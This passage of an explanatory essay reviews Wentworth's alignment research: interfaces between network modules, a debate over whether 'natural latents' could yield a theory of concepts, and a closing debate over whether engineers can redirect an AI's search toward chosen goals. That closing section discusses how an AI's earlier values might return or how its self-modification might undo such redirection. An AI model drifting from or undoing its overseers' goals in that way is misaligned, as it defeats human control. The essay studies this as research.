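A middle interface that allows many outputs makes the first component's job easy, but the second component then has to handle all of them. The best compromises use two or three levels. Nobody specified these levels for the circuit, so an engineer who knew the principle could predict something about its internal signals from the task alone.

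This combines the two ideas that McDougall, Bushnaq and their colleagues worked on in 2022, since breadth now determines what passes between modules. It is not the theorem they wanted, because it starts with the division into two components already in place. It also depends on the guess in step 4, and a local search may not find the interfaces with the most settings.

A commenter raised a different problem, that the parameters of real networks rarely have much freedom to vary, because a network can always use spare ones to memorise more examples or predict slightly better. As training continues, the constraints would tighten until almost nothing was free. Some freedom always remains, such as the freedom to reorder a network's neurons, but it reveals nothing because it is there whatever the network has learned. The commenter suggested applying the method to one input at a time instead of to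 the average over all training data. The part of a network that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely on the many inputs that have nothing to do with Paris, and the pattern of when each part is free could reveal what it is for.

### Is there a formula for concepts?

Readers criticised the 2025 update at length, and some doubted that there was a general theory to find. One accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to the most general principles instead of working up to them step by step, a mistake Francis Bacon had criticised four centuries earlier. As evidence, the reader said that natural latents seemed to lump together things that linguists separate early on, such as a particular tree and the concept "tree".

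The theory can partly meet this objection by treating a particular tree and the concept of a tree as different latents. A particular tree links many observations of the same object, while the concept links many different trees. Wentworth and Lorell had also applied their conditions to grouping things into categories. But the critic's point was about method, and it has some merit, because gases and coin flips, which the theory explains well, were among the examples it started from.

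A second commenter thought that asking for the formula for good concepts was like asking for the formula for a strong economy, because many separate ideas go into both. The commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had advanced the understanding of concepts as much as Wentworth and Lorell had. The first critic strongly disagreed with that figure and rated Wentworth's philosophical writing on alignment above most academic philosophy, but still doubted that the mathematics was useful. The second commenter then said that the number might be nearer 1,000 but was very unlikely to be 100.

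Neither number is based on a count, and the comparison with economics can support either side. Economists have no formula for prosperity, but they have general results about narrower matters, such as when trade benefits both parties. Natural latents could be a result of that kind even if no complete theory of concepts exists. Wentworth's plan would still need more than that, because he wants to find human concepts inside a network reliably.

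### Can engineers redirect a mind?

Wentworth preferred to find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and redirect its search process toward that goal. The first critic doubted that an AI would have the right concepts. Love and humour may come naturally to humans because of how their minds work, and an AI with a different design might not develop them. Even if it did, how people's values change as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on their minds' design. Another reader argued that a humanlike design would help an AI to have human concepts but would not help engineers point the AI at them, which a good outcome requires.

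The second commenter attacked the idea of redirection itself, arguing that a person's values consist of habits, drives, principles and relationships spread throughout the mind, so there is no single place to insert a new goal. The commenter doubted that any small change to the brain of a smart person with 50 years on a desert island and plenty of food could make them spend much of that time on one unfamiliar problem in number theory. Sooner or later they would wonder why they were doing it. Stopping them from wondering would be hard without damaging their mathematical ability, since solving a difficult problem also requires asking which questions are worth pursuing.

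In reply, another reader observed that people can easily imagine having quite different goals and plan for them nearly as well as for their real ones. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, each of which briefly becomes the goal. Both suggest that the ability to plan is largely separate from any particular goal, at least for short periods. An engineer might be able to use this same ability to keep an AI working on a different goal.

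The critic accepted this for a ten-minute task but thought that a person's older values would return over a longer period. After spending a few hours trying to construct a counterexample, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about keeping a mind on a well-defined research problem for years, if losing about nine tenths of its effort was acceptable. The critic still thought that redirecting an AI towards human values would be much harder, because the redirection would have to survive everything the AI later learned and every change it made to itself.
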